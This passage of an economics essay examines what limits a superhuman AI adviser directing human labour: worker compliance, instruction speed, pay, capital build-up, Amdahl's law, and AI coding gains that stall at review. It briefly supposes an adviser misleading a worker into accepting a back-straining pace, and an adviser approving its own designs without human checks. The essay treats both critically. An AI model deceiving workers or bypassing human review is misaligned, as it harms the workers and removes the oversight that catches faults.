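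Cameras and microphones on every worker would supply much of the missing information, and the adviser could ask about the rest. A locked gate or a broken conveyor would then delay the work only once. But people would still control what they revealed about themselves. A reader's comment on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026) gives the example of a carpenter. A superintelligence could work out what it takes to make a chair without asking her, but it would find it much harder to discover how much pay she would accept for a job, because only she knows and she may prefer not to say.

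### How fast can people take in instructions?

A better adviser can reduce workers' physical strain by rotating their tasks, planning rests and giving heavy lifts to machines, but it cannot make them hear, understand and react much faster than they do now. This limit matters most when the adviser directs work step by step.

A clear speaker says about 150 words a minute, so a 12-word instruction takes almost five seconds. Amazon's pickers handle an item every 13 or 14 seconds. Stopping to listen to 12 words before each item would cut a picker's output by more than a quarter, but she would lose nothing if she could listen to the next instruction while finishing the last one. Spoken direction therefore limits output only when the words take longer than the action, or when listening distracts her from it.

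A picture or a light is often quicker, as the projector was in the Lego trial by Funk and colleagues. An adviser could choose the fastest signal for each step and use fewer words as a worker learned. An experienced electrician only needs to hear which socket to replace, while a beginner might need 50 instructions for the same job. Beginners could therefore gain the most from step-by-step direction, but it would also slow them down the most.

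Some skills require people to react faster than they can follow instructions. A welder adjusts her hand continuously as the metal melts. If the adviser sees the seam overheating and says "faster", the torch may burn a hole before she can hear the word, understand it and move. The adviser could warn her earlier or correct her on the next seam, but she needs practice before she can adjust automatically. Alternatively, the adviser could give the job to someone with steadier hands or redesign the joint so that it needs no weld.

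### Winning compliance

An adviser could try to overcome people's reluctance by explaining its instructions, training them to work with less supervision, or designing rewards that the owner would pay them.

Explanation works best on people who object because they have misunderstood. A manager who thinks the software is taking workers away too early might change her mind if it showed her that the late truck would not arrive for another hour. The adviser could fit the explanation to what each person already knows, which no human manager has time to do for thousands of people. But explanations take up working time. A five-minute explanation of the plan takes up about 1% of an eight-hour shift, while a ten-second explanation of every ten-second step would halve output. The adviser would therefore have to explain the overall plan and ask people to trust it on the details.

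Better explanations do less to persuade workers who already understand what they are being asked to do. A picker who knows that a faster rate will hurt her back may become more opposed to it if the adviser explains it honestly. A very persuasive adviser might win her over by misleading her, but if she or her colleagues found out, they would have good reason to doubt its later instructions, including those meant to keep them safe.

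Training reduces the number of instructions that people need and lets them deal with surprises, but it also makes them more valuable. If an adviser teaches 100 beginners to assemble turbines, those workers can ask the owner for better pay or leave for another employer. Directing them one step at a time through a headset keeps them easier to replace but leaves them helpless when the headset fails. The adviser cannot fully avoid this trade-off, although an owner who pays trained workers well may not mind it.

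Pay can settle many conflicts, but the last few people may be expensive to persuade. Suppose an owner wants 100 workers to adopt a new method. The most willing would do it for an extra $1 a day, the next for $2, and so on up to $100. Offering everyone $70 gets 70 workers to comply and costs $4,900 a day. Getting all 100 requires offering $100 each, which costs $10,000 a day. In the model with *m* at 0.6, that extra $5,100 raises output by about 14%, from 1.47 to 1.67 times the old level. The extra pay is worthwhile only if the added output brings in more than $5,100 a day.

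If the adviser knew the least extra pay each worker would accept to comply, the owner could pay exactly that, and full compliance would cost $5,050. But workers who realized that their pay depended on the adviser's guess would have an incentive to seem reluctant. They would also compare pay, and the worker getting an extra $1 would probably object if a colleague got $100 for the same work. Alibaba's pickers worked faster when they believed that the system treated everyone alike, so setting pay individually might reduce some of the effort it was meant to buy.

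### Waiting for equipment

Advice can improve the use of existing machines at once, but building more takes time. American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value per dollar of physical capital in 2022, according to figures that a Forethought note cites. Even if they put all of that into new capital, doubling their capital would take about two years. One of the note's authors apparently adds in the comments that only about a fifth of today's output goes into investment, which would stretch the two years to about ten. If AI control made the process 2 to 4 times as fast, as the appendix assumes, doubling would still take two and a half to five years, unless people consumed much less.

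A new factory normally takes one to two years to build, although some very ambitious ones have taken less than a year. An adviser could first switch existing factories to more urgent products, as the United States did in the Second World War. This could matter a great deal in a conflict, but the country would make fewer of the old products.

Some steps cannot go faster, however many people and machines are available. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, lists laboratory experiments, clinical trials, shipping and regulatory approval among the steps that AI agents can't shortcut. It adds the time these steps take to the time people spend thinking and checking. An adviser could reduce the number of experiments by choosing them better, and a government could waive its own approvals, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set.

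As other steps get faster, a fixed step takes up more of the total time and limits the overall gain. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including ten for concrete to set. If better direction makes everything else ten times as fast, the other 90 days shrink to nine, but the project still takes 19 days, so it is only 5.3 times as fast. One critic on LessWrong faulted *The Industrial Explosion* as a whole for ignoring this law, mainly with robot factories in mind.

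A superhuman adviser might escape the limits of human bodies by designing robots for people to build, but not immediately. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant argues that the humanoid robots then on sale were much worse than people at handling objects, partly because a hand has so many touch sensors. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a theoretical reason that people could remain necessary for longer. It considers an economy that needs some physical task to keep growing, and proves that people will go on doing some of that task if replacing them all would take more computing power than the world will ever have. The result depends heavily on the assumed limit on computing power, and a superhuman adviser might find ways to control a robot with much less of it.

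### More code, few more releases

Much of a gain at one stage of production can disappear before the next, even in computer programming, where work doesn't have to wait for a physical process such as concrete setting. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The tools together raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of finished versions they released by 30%. In four large app stores, total use of new apps did not rise.

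The likely reason is that people still have to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI output can substitute for this human effort, and find that it hardly can. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if the two are useful only in fixed proportions and grows as one can more easily replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25. For a single stage that depends equally on code (*A*) and human effort (*H*), both starting at 1, that gives

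output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. If code and human effort both double, output doubles. Weighting the two equally simplifies the full model, which has several stages, but it shows why even faster coding would add almost nothing.

Counting releases may understate the gain, because a release could contain more or better software than before. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, and they warn that their numbers may not carry over to other industries. Physical production might well lose more of the gain, since factories wait for parts and transport as well as for reviewers. An adviser that designed 100 new pumps a day would help little if the test laboratory could check only one a day.

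However, the adviser could also direct the laboratory, whereas the AI tools mostly affected the writing of code. Better tools have already moved some of the gain to later stages. Autocomplete, which only suggests code as a developer types, raised releases by 10%, while all the tools together raised them by 30%. An owner could go further by letting the adviser approve its own designs. That would remove the slow human check, but if one of the pumps had a fault, nobody would find it until factories had built thousands of them.
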